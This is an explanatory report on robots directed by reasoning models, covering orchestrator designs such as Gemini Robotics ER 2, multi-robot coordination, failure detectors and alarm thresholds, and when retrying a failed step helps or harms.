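# Oversight and reliability of robots that correct their own errors and work in teams

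## What are these robots, and how do they correct themselves and work together?

Agentic robots are robots directed by a general reasoning model. Given a goal in ordinary language, the model plans the steps, starts each one, compares the outcome with the goal and changes the plan if they differ. Some also split tasks with other machines.

Most earlier robots followed fixed programs or a person's remote control, and Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most still do. Planners that use a language model and feedback appeared in 2022. One of the first, *Inner Monologue*, gave the language model a text report on the outcome of each step, so the next step could depend on it.

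Alongside the planners, researchers developed action models (also called vision-language-action models or VLAs), which turn camera images and a short instruction into movement. In *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey of the field, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that action models cannot by themselves consistently keep track of a long task, adapt to a changing scene and recover from failures. In Google DeepMind's own tests, reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the company's newest action model scored 74.2% on general pick-and-place with a two-armed Franka robot. If six placements in a row each succeeded independently at that rate, only about one sequence in six would finish without a mistake. A robot that can detect a bad placement and repeat it is much more likely to complete all six.

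### The parts-packing example

This example describes a small, invented packing cell. A mobile robot fetches parts from shelves, and a fixed arm packs them into trays. Both robots read and write a shared scene record, which lists the objects in the cell, their locations, and which tasks are open or complete. The general term for such a record is shared semantic state. An inventory system holds the list of parts for each tray. One person supervises the cell.

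### The layers of the design

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes the upper half of the usual design. A reasoning model at the top, called the orchestrator, breaks a task into steps and decides when each step is complete before moving on to the next. An action model carries out the steps. The orchestrator reaches the action model through a tool call (a structured request to other software), just as it would reach a web search or a database.

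The team gives the example of a robot told to pack a suitcase for London. The orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, decides that a rain jacket is needed, and instructs the action model to put the jacket in the luggage, without passing on the forecast. The action model divides that instruction into segments of a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and may divide those again into primitive motions such as closing the gripper. The orchestrator does not handle details such as finger positions.

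The action model sits above safety functions and conventional controllers like those in any industrial arm. In the packing cell, the parts work together as follows.

| Component | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The supervisor's request, camera frames, the scene record, results of earlier calls | Text: an instruction, a tool call or a question |
| Action model | One short instruction and live camera images | A stream of movement commands for the arm |
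| Navigation service | A named destination | A route for the mobile robot |
| Conventional controllers | Movement commands or a route | Motor currents |
| Safety functions | Signals from scanners, force sensors and stop buttons | A lower speed or a protective stop |
| Inventory system | A query about a tray | A list of parts and shelves |

A protective stop is a halt that a safety function triggers, for instance when a scanner detects a person too close to the arm. Engineers usually keep such functions separate from the reasoning model because they must work even when every layer above them is wrong. In the Gemini Robotics Team's scheme, the upper layers can still trigger low-level safety systems such as collision avoidance.

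Each of the upper layers causes some failures of its own. The team tested the design on eight long tasks, including sorting rubbish by local rules and putting blocks in a drawer in nine steps, and classified the failures by cause. With their specialised orchestrator, the failure rate was 22%: 9% from a wrong plan or instruction, 4% from ending a step too early or too late, and 9% from the action model failing to carry out the instruction. With an off-the-shelf model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as orchestrator, the failure rate was 44.5%, including 25.5% from wrong plans. Both systems used the same action model, but its failures fell from 13% with Gemini to 9% with the specialised orchestrator. Clearer instructions may explain the drop, but it is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

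Other developers have arrived at similar structures. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes Physical Agency, which places an orchestrator above existing robot skills. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) presents an open system with five layers, from the agent software at the top to the robot's native software at the bottom. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists many reasoning models for robots, including Embodied-R1.5, which has a loop of planning and correction within the model.

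The boundary between orchestrator and action model is not fixed, however. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, can directly issue movement commands for a robot's hand without training for the task. Its success rate averaged 22.48% over 42 simulated tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best purpose-trained policy in the comparison. Both rates are low, and running so large a model in the control loop adds cost and delay, according to the survey. These are reasons to keep the layers separate for now.

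### One cycle, step by step

Suppose the supervisor asks for tray 14, which needs a bearing and five bolts. The orchestrator first observes by reading recent camera frames and the scene record and querying the inventory system for the parts list. It then plans by ordering the steps and choosing a robot for each. Next it issues a call, such as a request to the navigation service with "shelf C" as the destination. The mobile robot acts on the call, and its own controller steers the wheels without further help from the orchestrator. When the navigation service reports arrival, the orchestrator checks the report against a camera frame.

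If the check passes, the orchestrator marks the step complete in the scene record and continues. If the bearing slips as the arm places it and the slot is still empty, the orchestrator can retry with the same instruction or a better one ("pick up the bearing beside the tray"). A well-designed system gives it a retry budget, which is a limit on attempts, time or force after which it must change the plan or ask a person. Asking sooner makes sense if the evidence is unclear, such as when the arm blocks the camera's view of the slot.

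The loop depends on the success detector, the component that checks whether a step succeeded. It may be the orchestrator or a separate model. If it classifies the empty slot as full, the system records the bearing as packed, the tray moves on, and nothing prompts either robot to return to it. A failed step that the system records as a success is called a silent failure.

The action model can also correct errors without the orchestrator. The Gemini Robotics Team describe a trial in which a humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The action model writes out short intermediate steps in words before the robot moves, and its next step was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. This kind of recovery is fast, but a supervisor who sees only the orchestrator's messages would not learn that the robot had dropped anything.

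### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning") on 30 July 2026, together with two action models. Its developers built it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, and added training data on physical tasks. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text. ER 2 therefore cannot move anything unless another program reads that text and acts on it.

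Google's developer guide, *Robotics with streaming*, shows how the connection works. The developer declares each of the robot's abilities as a function with a name, a description and a list of parameters. In the guide's example, the function "navigate" takes the name of a waypoint. The developer then opens a session that lasts as long as the task and streams camera frames and sound into it. When ER 2 selects an action, it emits a tool call, and the developer's program runs the action on the robot and sends back the result. ER 2 uses that result to select the next action, so no one has to write out the full sequence in advance.

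Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say that the model can "think" about what comes next while the robot is moving, which removes the pauses earlier robots made between steps. According to the guide, though, developers must mark physical actions as "blocking", so that ER 2 waits for one to finish before it chooses another. Meanwhile, the session stays open and the model can keep processing camera video. Video triggers reasoning only when a text or audio prompt comes with it. Google's solution is a "heartbeat", in which the developer's program sends the latest frame once a second with a short text. The text requires the model to choose explicitly whether to acknowledge that the step is going well, start the next step, or reset and tell the user that the goal is complete.

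The heartbeat text in Google's sample has no instructions for handling a failed step, so a developer who wants dependable retries has to add them. The interface also accepts at most one video frame a second. A bearing that falls from a metre up reaches the floor in less than half a second, so the entire fall can happen between frames, and ER 2 would have to infer it from an empty gripper.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, at directing tools in three settings: with a real action model, with a simulated one, and with a person moving the robot by remote control. The third is perhaps the most informative, since a competent human operator removes most of the action model's errors and leaves the orchestrator's. The scores are lower for judging how far a task has advanced, with 57.4% of frames placed in the correct one of five bands. All these figures come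 from the company itself.

### Two robots on one task

The July release also introduced teamwork. Google's demonstration pairs Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik, with the F3 Duo, a two-armed robot from Franka. MindStudio's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on a software vendor's blog, describes the two tidying a garage together. Hansen and Xu write that different machines communicate "via a shared semantic understanding" and so hand work to one another. The phrase suggests that the robots share a description of objects and their states, such as that an object is the bearing, that it is in the left bin, and that the arm is waiting for it. Robots with different bodies can all use such a description, even though they can make little use of one another's joint angles.

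Hansen and Xu do not explain what form this shared understanding takes, but the developer guide includes a sample function that a robot can use to send a message to a named recipient, either the user or another robot ("duo" in the example), while speaking it aloud. The robot thus sends a request to another robot the same way it commands an arm, by calling a function. The guide also mentions robots exchanging the state of a task and delegating parts of it through a shared session. The shared understanding may be little more than such messages, interpreted at both ends by the same kind of model.

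*HoloAgent-0* (2026), a research system, has a more explicit mechanism. All its robots write their observations and the outcomes of their actions into one three-dimensional memory, and each entry includes its time, its spatial evidence and the identity of the robot that reported it. The coordinating software assigns each step according to a robot's capability, location, availability and safety state. While they work, the robots report their position, sensor health, progress and any failure, and the software can transfer a step to another robot if the first is blocked. In the packing cell, this would let the arm use the position of a bearing that only the mobile robot had seen.

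Google's demonstration shows only that two particular robots have worked together on camera. Hansen and Xu don't say how many attempts, failures or human interventions there were, either for this demonstration or for a second one, in which ER 2 directs Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a popcorn snack. Google has published the code for the second demonstration, and anyone with a Spot can try it.

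Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, states that multiple robots can recognise one another's physical strengths and delegate tasks autonomously. The demonstration supports only the more modest claim in the company's *Gemini Robotics 2*, that two robots can divide the labour of a single task. Parada writes that robots now execute sequences lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions "more reliably", but she gives no rate. The Gadgeteer's *Google’s Gemini Robotics ER 2 Wants to Run the Whole Robot Crew* points out that Google has not disclosed how often a person has to step in.

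### What Google permits users to do with it

In the model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models "for safety-critical applications or work". This includes healthcare, transportation and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The company also requires users to exercise discretion before any production, commercial or public use.

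The last part of that instruction is broad. A mobile robot that shares an aisle with people can injure someone if it malfunctions, so on a strict reading the ban might cover the packing cell. On a more workable reading, the model may plan the packing as long as no one's safety depends on the plan being right. The separate safety functions would then have to keep people safe whatever ER 2 produces.

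The same reasoning applies to a safety stop that Google promotes. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear, and Parada calls such a stop a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. Google has published no success rate for this feature. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the equivalent feature in the previous generation is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together prevent most accidents. By that reasoning, the model's stop is a useful extra safeguard but cannot replace the scanner.

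Google's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, lists further limits. ER 2 is a preview that can give incorrect information, especially in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations, and it takes longer on harder queries. The user is responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe. The documentation also shows how quickly the orchestrator at the top of the stack can change. Google retired ER 1.6 on 31 August 2026, a month after releasing ER 2, and advised developers to substitute the new model's name in their code. That edit takes a minute, but a company that had spent months testing its robots with ER 1.6 would have tested a system it could no longer use.

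### Safety, reliability and oversight

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions and over a stated period. Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm, especially to people. Oversight is people's ability to find out what a system is doing and to correct or stop it in time.

A robot can be reliable without being safe. The mobile robot might bring 998 of every 1,000 parts to the right place, which most managers would call reliable, but take a blind corner at full speed on every trip. The delivery figures would not show this danger, because a near miss with a pedestrian still ends in a delivery. A scanner that halts the robot whenever anyone comes within four metres would make it safer, but in a busy aisle the robot might then stand still for half the shift, and the trays would go out late.

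Stopping is not always safe, either. An arm that freezes while holding a heavy casting above someone's hands has not reached a safe state. In a safe state, the robot, its load and the people nearby are not exposed to unacceptable risk.

Self-correction mainly improves reliability. A second attempt at the bearing makes a full tray more likely, but it doesn't protect the supervisor who reaches in to help at the same moment. Oversight is separate from both reliability and safety. The supervisor may have a stop button and a screen that reads "tray 14 packed", but if the slot is in fact empty, nothing on the screen gives a reason to press the button. A screen with every camera frame from both robots would contain the evidence, but one person could hardly watch it all day and do anything else.

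## Can a robot tell that a step has failed?

If the screen reads "tray 14 packed" but the bearing's slot is empty, some component has to detect that the record is wrong. A success detector checks whether a step worked after the step ends. A runtime monitor checks the step while it is running and raises an alarm if it appears to be going wrong. Many systems use one model for both jobs.

Either component can miss a failure or raise a false alarm on a good step. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 5% of steps fail, a detector that approves every step is 95% accurate but catches no failures. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted. By this measure, a detector that approves every step scores 50%, no better than guessing.

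Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Images or video, judged by a vision-language model | A misplaced object, a spill, a drop | A part that is not fully seated, or anything the arm hides |
| The action model's internal signals | Early signs that a movement is going wrong | A wrong instruction that the arm carries out well |
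| Departure from successful runs | Unfamiliar scenes, erratic movement | Failures that look normal (and it flags harmless novelty) |
| Force, weight or gripper width | An empty gripper, a tray that is too light | The right part in the wrong slot |

### Asking a model to look

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. The developer gives it the robot's instruction and some camera frames and asks whether the task succeeded. The same model can check any robot's work without access to the software that moves the arm.

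*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell failed attempts from successful ones, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong judgement in four. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved. When it depended on physical contact, such as whether a bearing sat in its slot or rested on the rim, they did little better than guessing, and none exceeded 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly.

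When the evidence was ambiguous, the models also tended to answer that the attempt had succeeded, so unclear failures could go unreported. More reasoning did not remove this bias, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the picture to the region that decides the outcome takes almost no effort, but it raised the best model's score by only a little over two percentage points. In the packing cell, cropping would mean sending the judge a close-up of the slot instead of a view of the whole bench.

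Training models specifically to detect robot failures has had mixed results. All five purpose-built detectors in *FailBench* scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. The open judge in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) did better, reaching 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by the type of robot it had trained on. For 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, Chen reports a different measure, AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random failure as more suspect than a random success (0.5 is chance). The judge scored 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the model Chen had started from. Specialised training may therefore suit a company that packs the same trays with the same arm for years, but do little for one that keeps changing its robots.

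Computing power is a further limit. According to *ReAP* (2026), many visual monitors use models with billions of parameters and need far more computing than lightweight monitors that run at every step.

### What ER 2's scores measure

Google's ER 2, the orchestrator described earlier, also judges progress from video. Google's developer page *Video understanding* shows how to prompt it for the two judgements that the company has scored.

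In the developer's progress classification test, ER 2 must choose which of five bands a task has reached, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Its score of 57.4% is well above the 20% that random guessing would give if the bands were equally common. The score doesn't show how far off the wrong answers were, because being one band out counts the same as being four bands out. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model can tell when a step has finished, because the top band covers both a seated bearing and a nearly seated one. A step can also fail at any level of progress. If the bearing slips halfway through, "40–60%" may be the correct answer, but it wouldn't reveal the slip, although several identical answers in a row would suggest that the robot is stuck.

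For moment finding, the developer asks for the second at which the task was completed and allows the answer that it never was. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds, but they don't define how close an answer must be to count as accurate. The test measures timing, which is useful for deciding when to stop pouring coffee. It is a weaker guide to failure detection because Hansen and Xu don't separate out the videos in which the event never happened, which would show how often ER 2 accepts a failed step. Whether a second matters depends on the job. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 24 centimetres in 0.96 seconds, but a late answer matters less for a bearing that will sit in its tray for another minute.

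Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 did best among the models they compared on success detection itself, from both images and video. That test is closer to what the packing cell needs, but it is also the company's own.

### RoboMonitor

Recordings of failures are scarce, but most robot developers have many hours of ordinary runs. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), from a team based mainly at Siemens, uses the ordinary runs first. The team starts with a general vision-language model and trains its visual part on 25 hours of unlabelled recordings from several cameras, covering 12 tasks and two types of robot. The model learns to predict features of a later view from the current view and the robot's commands, to infer the commands from the change between views, and to fill in masked parts of an image.

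The second stage needs labels for only 52 or 100 runs. The labels mark the phase of the task (such as picking, handing over or placing), any failure, and completion. Once installed, RoboMonitor takes the instruction and the last eight time steps of camera images, and outputs the current phase and the probabilities of failure and completion. It needs no data from the action model, so a developer can replace that model without rebuilding the monitor's inputs.

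An orchestrator can make little use of a monitor that keeps switching between "pick" and "place". Ajith and colleagues therefore train the model on every time step in a window, and penalise it when its answers for the same moment differ between overlapping windows. With this training, false changes of phase in Qwen3-VL, a general model, fell from 15.2% to 5.0%.

The team then connected RoboMonitor to an orchestrator in a real two-armed cell that packs reels into a tote. There were 18 failures over 40 trials. RoboMonitor detected 15 of them, and the orchestrator's predefined recovery routines fixed 13 of those, so the system detected and fixed 72% of its failures. It completed 35 of the 40 trials and never started an unnecessary recovery. Each judgement took about a fifth of a second. In a simulated sorting task, RoboMonitor detected 11 of 12 failures, and all 11 recoveries worked.

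These results are among the more useful in the field because they come from a real robot cell running the whole loop, but the samples are small. With 18 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 96%. Although no false recoveries occurred in 40 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% of trials.

Results were worse on a harder offline test. Ajith and colleagues scored failure detection by average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are real as the detector is set to catch more failures. RoboMonitor scored 72.0% after training on 100 labelled runs. With 52 runs, it scored only 45.9%, while Robometer scored 59.4%. ER 2, which received a few labelled examples in its prompt and no extra training, scored 32.5%. The other models had an advantage because they had trained on the same four tasks, but the results still suggest that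 a few examples in a prompt are a poor substitute for training on the cell's own work.

RoboMonitor also assigns a single phase to the whole scene at each moment, so it cannot represent two arms doing unrelated jobs. The packing cell would probably need one monitor for the fixed arm and another for the mobile robot.

### Reading the action model's internal signals

An action model computes long lists of numbers, called internal features, as it turns camera images into movement commands. *SAFE* (2025), by Gu and colleagues, reports that these features look alike when the model is failing, even across different tasks. The team trained a small network, one or two layers deep, to turn the features into a failure score at each moment. Training required only a success or failure label for each whole run.

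The detector's better version reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on simulated tasks it had not trained on, against 0.74 for the best alternative. It also did best on a real Franka arm, in tests drawn from 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs each. It added less than a millisecond per step, far less computing time than having a large model watch.

The method's design limits it in two ways. If the orchestrator requests the wrong bolt, the action model may pick it up smoothly and show no sign of trouble. The detector also needs access to the action model's internal features, which a company may not have if it rents the model through an interface.

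Scores on such tests can also overstate how well a detector works, because a failed run often continues until a time limit and so lasts longer than a successful one. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found that counting elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly in their simulations, where every failure was a timeout. When they limited a monitor based on lack of progress to the early part of each run, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

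Later work has therefore focused on predicting failures before they happen. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector trained on the aftermath of a failure learns what a dropped object looks like, when it should learn what precedes a drop. Their detector, VLA-TuG, trains only on the part of a failed run before the failure. It also predicts the likely type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement, which could help an orchestrator choose a response.

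In simulated tests of a skill entirely missing from the training data, VLA-TuG's early-detection score was 30% higher than that of the stronger SAFE variant. On real robots, both methods did only slightly better than chance on tasks left out of training. VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE 25.1, on a scale where flagging runs at random from the start would score 20 and perfect early detection would score 100. Some of the error may come from the labels, because Gemini 3.5 Flash, not a person, marked when each failure occurred.

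### Comparing a run with successful ones

Collecting failures on purpose is expensive and can be unsafe, and no collection will include every failure that occurs later. Some methods instead learn what success looks like and flag departures from it. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes several. FAIL-Detect looks for situations unlike those in successful runs. FIPER combines the novelty of the camera view with the spread of the action model's possible movements. Sentinel checks whether successive plans agree and uses a vision-language model to assess progress. The detector in ARMADA, a system in which a person takes over failing robots, also compares each run with reference trajectories.

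Novelty is an imperfect sign of failure. A new brand of bolt might trigger an alarm even though the arm handles it well. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes novelty detection too strict for general-purpose robots, which constantly meet new tasks. In their tests, one novelty detector's AUROC fell from 0.75 on familiar tasks to 0.66 on new ones.

Checking for consistency can miss a failure, because an arm that moves steadily towards the wrong slot produces plans that agree with one another. It can also be slow, since some versions require the action model to produce many candidate movements at every step. Generating ten candidates instead of one made one common action model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

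*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a variant that slightly changes the action model's parameters and measures how much the resulting movements differ. Large differences suggest that the situation is unfamiliar to the model. This method needs no recorded failures either, but it may miss an error when the altered copies all make the same mistake.

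### Force, weight and other independent evidence

A scale under the tray in the packing cell would respond to a missing bearing regardless of what the camera showed. If the bearing weighs 200 grams and the scale is accurate to 5 grams, an empty slot is easy to detect. But the scale could not detect a bearing in the wrong slot or distinguish two bolts of equal weight. Gripper width and force readings also catch some failures and miss others. They show immediately that the fingers have closed on nothing, but reveal little about where a part ended up after its release.

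A robot's joint motion can reveal that a step has failed, but how reliably seems to depend on the task. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) examined simulated runs that the robot's own check had recorded as successes. The robot's two arms either passed a cube between them or inserted a peg. A detector that used only joint velocities found 97% of the runs that had actually failed in the cube task but 65% in the peg task, where a detector using the camera found 94%.

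Bedi warns that even these joint figures are too optimistic, because the velocity differences were about one part in a thousand and noise in a real robot's sensors would hide them. He also found no measurable improvement from adding force data, so a force sensor's usefulness depends on whether the failure changes the force.

Different test conditions explain much of the gap between the 94% for vision and the near-chance results on assembly in *FailBench*. Bedi trained his detector on a single task with clean, computer-generated images, in which the failed peg ended up away from its socket. Navasardyan and colleagues used recordings from many robots and cameras, including some of pegs that stopped just short. The packing cell would fall between the two, with a fixed camera and a known tray but real shadows and an arm that blocks the view.

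Some newer designs combine these sources. The monitor in *FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, uses contact forces, hand positions and object states as well as camera views. Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a camera check and a scale each missed 5% of empty slots, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one empty slot in 400. Using two cameras would help much less if the same arm blocked both.

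### Where to set the alarm

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the robot stops. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more steps that were going well.

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold from data. Suppose the packing cell's engineers set aside 99 successful runs that the detector has never seen. They note the highest failure score in each run, sort the 99 values from low to high, and set the threshold at the 95th. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions relative to those 99 values. Only five of these positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. SAFE uses a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because a score that is normal near the end may indicate a failure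 at the start.

This guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs but not missed failures. Even a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a higher rate.

The larger problem is that new runs may not resemble the old ones, as the method requires (statisticians call this condition exchangeability). A new lamp, a cluttered bench, a reworded instruction or an updated action model can shift all the scores while the threshold stays the same. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a detector modelled on SAFE to give 5% false alarms, but it flagged 26.5% of the successful runs on held-out simulated tasks.

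One response is to include some of the expected changes in the data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the detector and to set its threshold. Detection improved in simulation and on a real arm, though not always to a useful level. With one action model on the real arm, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed.

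Podolinsky and colleagues' procedure looks for a threshold that keeps false alarms below one limit and early detection above another, and it returns no threshold if the data cannot support both. In their simulated tests, it returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 cases, depending on the limits chosen. Where it did return a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for a standard conformal method. It is more useful for an engineer to learn before installation that no threshold meets both limits than to rely on a promised 5% error rate that turns out to be 26.5%.

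### What an alarm is worth

Even a detector that meets its targets can produce many false alarms, because good steps greatly outnumber bad ones. Suppose the packing cell carries out 1,000 steps, 50 of which fail, and the detector catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good steps. On average, it catches 47.5 failures, misses 2.5, and wrongly flags 47.5 of the 950 good steps. Half of its 95 alarms are therefore false, and two or three failures enter the record as successes.

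By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of steps that fail, *d* is the share of failures caught and *f* is the share of good steps flagged. Even with *d* fixed at 95%, small changes in *p* or *f* have a large effect on this share.

| Failures per 1,000 steps | Good steps flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
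|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 50 | 1% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 50 | 26.5% | 47.5 | 251.8 | 16% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

As the last row shows, when the robot fails less often, a larger share of its alarms is false, even though the detector has not changed. A supervisor who finds that five alarms in six are false may stop checking them carefully. The detector also misses fewer failures per thousand steps, but these still accumulate over a long task.

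Whether it is acceptable for half the alarms to be false depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm wastes perhaps a second if the robot only takes another photograph of the slot, but much more if it must abandon the task and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the break-even rate of false alarms for the second case, assuming that a reset uses ten times the resources of a typical successful run. In their simulations, 11% to 14% of runs failed. Even an ideal detector that identified every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it flagged more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs. A real monitor that caught 88% of failures had a break-even rate of 1.0% but flagged 7.3% of good runs, so the robot would have done better without it.

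Late alarms were part of the reason. That monitor raised its alarm, on average, at step 133 of a possible 220, after much of the time that stopping could have saved was already lost. A detector's accuracy score is a poor guide to its timing, so a buyer should also ask how long before or after the failure the alarm usually comes.

### Should the planner judge its own success?

In Google's design, the model that plans a task also decides whether each step has worked. The ER 2 model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists tool orchestration and success detection among the model's intended uses. This arrangement is simple and quick, and the planner already has the task's goal and history. It can also work fairly well. In the Gemini Robotics Team's tests, ending a step at the wrong time caused fewer failures than wrong plans or the action model did.

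When the orchestrator checks its own work, one misunderstanding can corrupt both the action and the check. If it mistakes an M6 bolt for an M8, it will send the arm to the wrong bin, make the same mistake when it looks at the tray, and record a success. A separately trained judge might make different mistakes and so catch this one. RoboMonitor and *FRAMES* both separate the monitor from the planner, and RoboMonitor's 15 detections out of 18 show that this can work in a real cell.

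They do not show that separating the judge from the planner made the system work. RoboMonitor had trained on the task it was watching, and a planner with the same training might have done equally well. In *FailBench* and *RoboJev*, specialised judges often did worse than general models on unfamiliar robots, which counts against the assumption that dedicated judges are inherently better. The bias towards "success" also affects separate judges, since the models in *FailBench* were assessing attempts they had not planned. None of these studies isolates the effect of self-judgement, which would require testing the same model on its own steps and on another planner's steps with the same evidence.

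Until someone tests this, the case for separate evidence is stronger. A second vision-language model that receives the same blocked camera view will probably give the same answer as the first. A scale reading does not depend on that view, or on the planner's estimate of which bolt it picked up. In the packing cell, the orchestrator could reasonably judge most steps itself, as long as it cannot mark a tray as packed when the weight is wrong. A wrong bolt of nearly the right weight would still get through, so the cell would need a close-up camera or a thread gauge to catch it.

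## When does trying again help, and when does it do harm?

When a check shows that the bearing's slot is empty, the orchestrator can respond in several ways, which differ in how much they change before the next attempt.

Repeating means sending the same instruction again. Rewinding restores an earlier state before the robot tries again, for example by returning the arm to its starting pose or moving a crooked bearing from the tray back to the bench. A local recovery goal removes one obstacle, such as a stray bolt in the slot, without changing the plan. Replanning changes the plan, perhaps by packing the bolts first while the mobile robot fetches another bearing. Handing over gives the problem to the supervisor.

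Whether trying again helps depends largely on what the failure did to the scene. *RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates "non-degrading" failures, which leave the scene much as it was, from "degrading" ones, which change it significantly. If the gripper closes beside a bottle of lotion and the bottle stays upright, the robot can repeat the grasp. If the bottle tips over or slides away, the grasping skill may no longer work, and the robot has to restore the scene before trying again.

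### How a failure report leads to a decision

EMERGE-Policy, a control system from Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), has an explicit procedure for this choice. Its orchestrator writes each step as a target, an intended change and a test for completion. For the bearing, these might be "bearing", "from bench to slot 3" and "seated in slot 3, gripper empty". Separate agents monitor the movement and check the result. When a step fails, the responsible agent returns a short report with the evidence, the type of failure, any changes and, if it can infer one, a likely cause.

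The orchestrator then retries the step, sets a local recovery goal or revises the plan. Suppose the report states that the bearing has rolled against the edge of the tray, where the fingers don't fit. The orchestrator adds "move the bearing to open bench" to a list called the Branch Stack, and works on the newest entry first. Once the bearing has been moved, the orchestrator deletes the entry and returns to the interrupted step, so the arm doesn't have to start the tray again. If recovery fails about twice in a row, the orchestrator revises the whole plan. The packing cell would have to add a call to a person, since none of the three responses includes one.

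Fang and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, where it succeeded in 99.2% of runs. The action model it used, Cosmos Policy, succeeded in 98.5% on its own. The gap was wider on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting, camera position, wording and layout. There, the system scored 93.9% and Cosmos Policy alone scored 82.2%.

It is unclear how much of that gain came from recovery. On LIBERO-Plus, the orchestrator had five extra camera views, and the researchers raised the limit on steps per run, which favours any system that tries again. EMERGE-Policy also predicts the results of several candidate movements before it chooses one, so it avoids some failures. Removing the agents that monitor and verify each step lowered performance by 2.7 percentage points, and removing the skill that scores outcomes lowered it by 8.3. No test removed the Branch Stack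 alone.

The team also had a real robot arm stack six paper cups into a pyramid. In 30 runs, they interrupted the arm and took apart some of what it had built, and it still finished 86% of the time. This is direct evidence that the system can recover from a changed scene, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Changing the cameras and using fewer of them did about as much harm, lowering success from 94% to 85%.

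### Recovery over a long task

RoboClaw's orchestrator checks the scene and the robot's status while each skill runs. After a failure, it can repeat the skill or switch to another. It replans if failures continue, and calls a person if its recovery fails or a safety condition applies. Li and colleagues tested RoboClaw on a two-armed mobile robot tidying a vanity table. The robot had to place a bottle of lotion, put a tube of primer in a drawer, insert a lipstick into a narrow slot and wipe up a spill.

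The RoboClaw paper reports a 25% improvement in success on long tasks over two baselines, based on 20 trials. One baseline was an action model trained on the same data but run without RoboClaw. The other was calculated by multiplying the four skills' success rates, which gives the chance of finishing with one attempt at each.

Plain repetition could produce a large gain over the second baseline, even if the robot never restored a scene. After five rounds of training, the four skills succeeded in 43, 40, 23 and 26 of 50 trials, and the product of those success rates is 16%. If the robot could retry each failed skill once, with the same chance of success both times, the product would rise to 51%.

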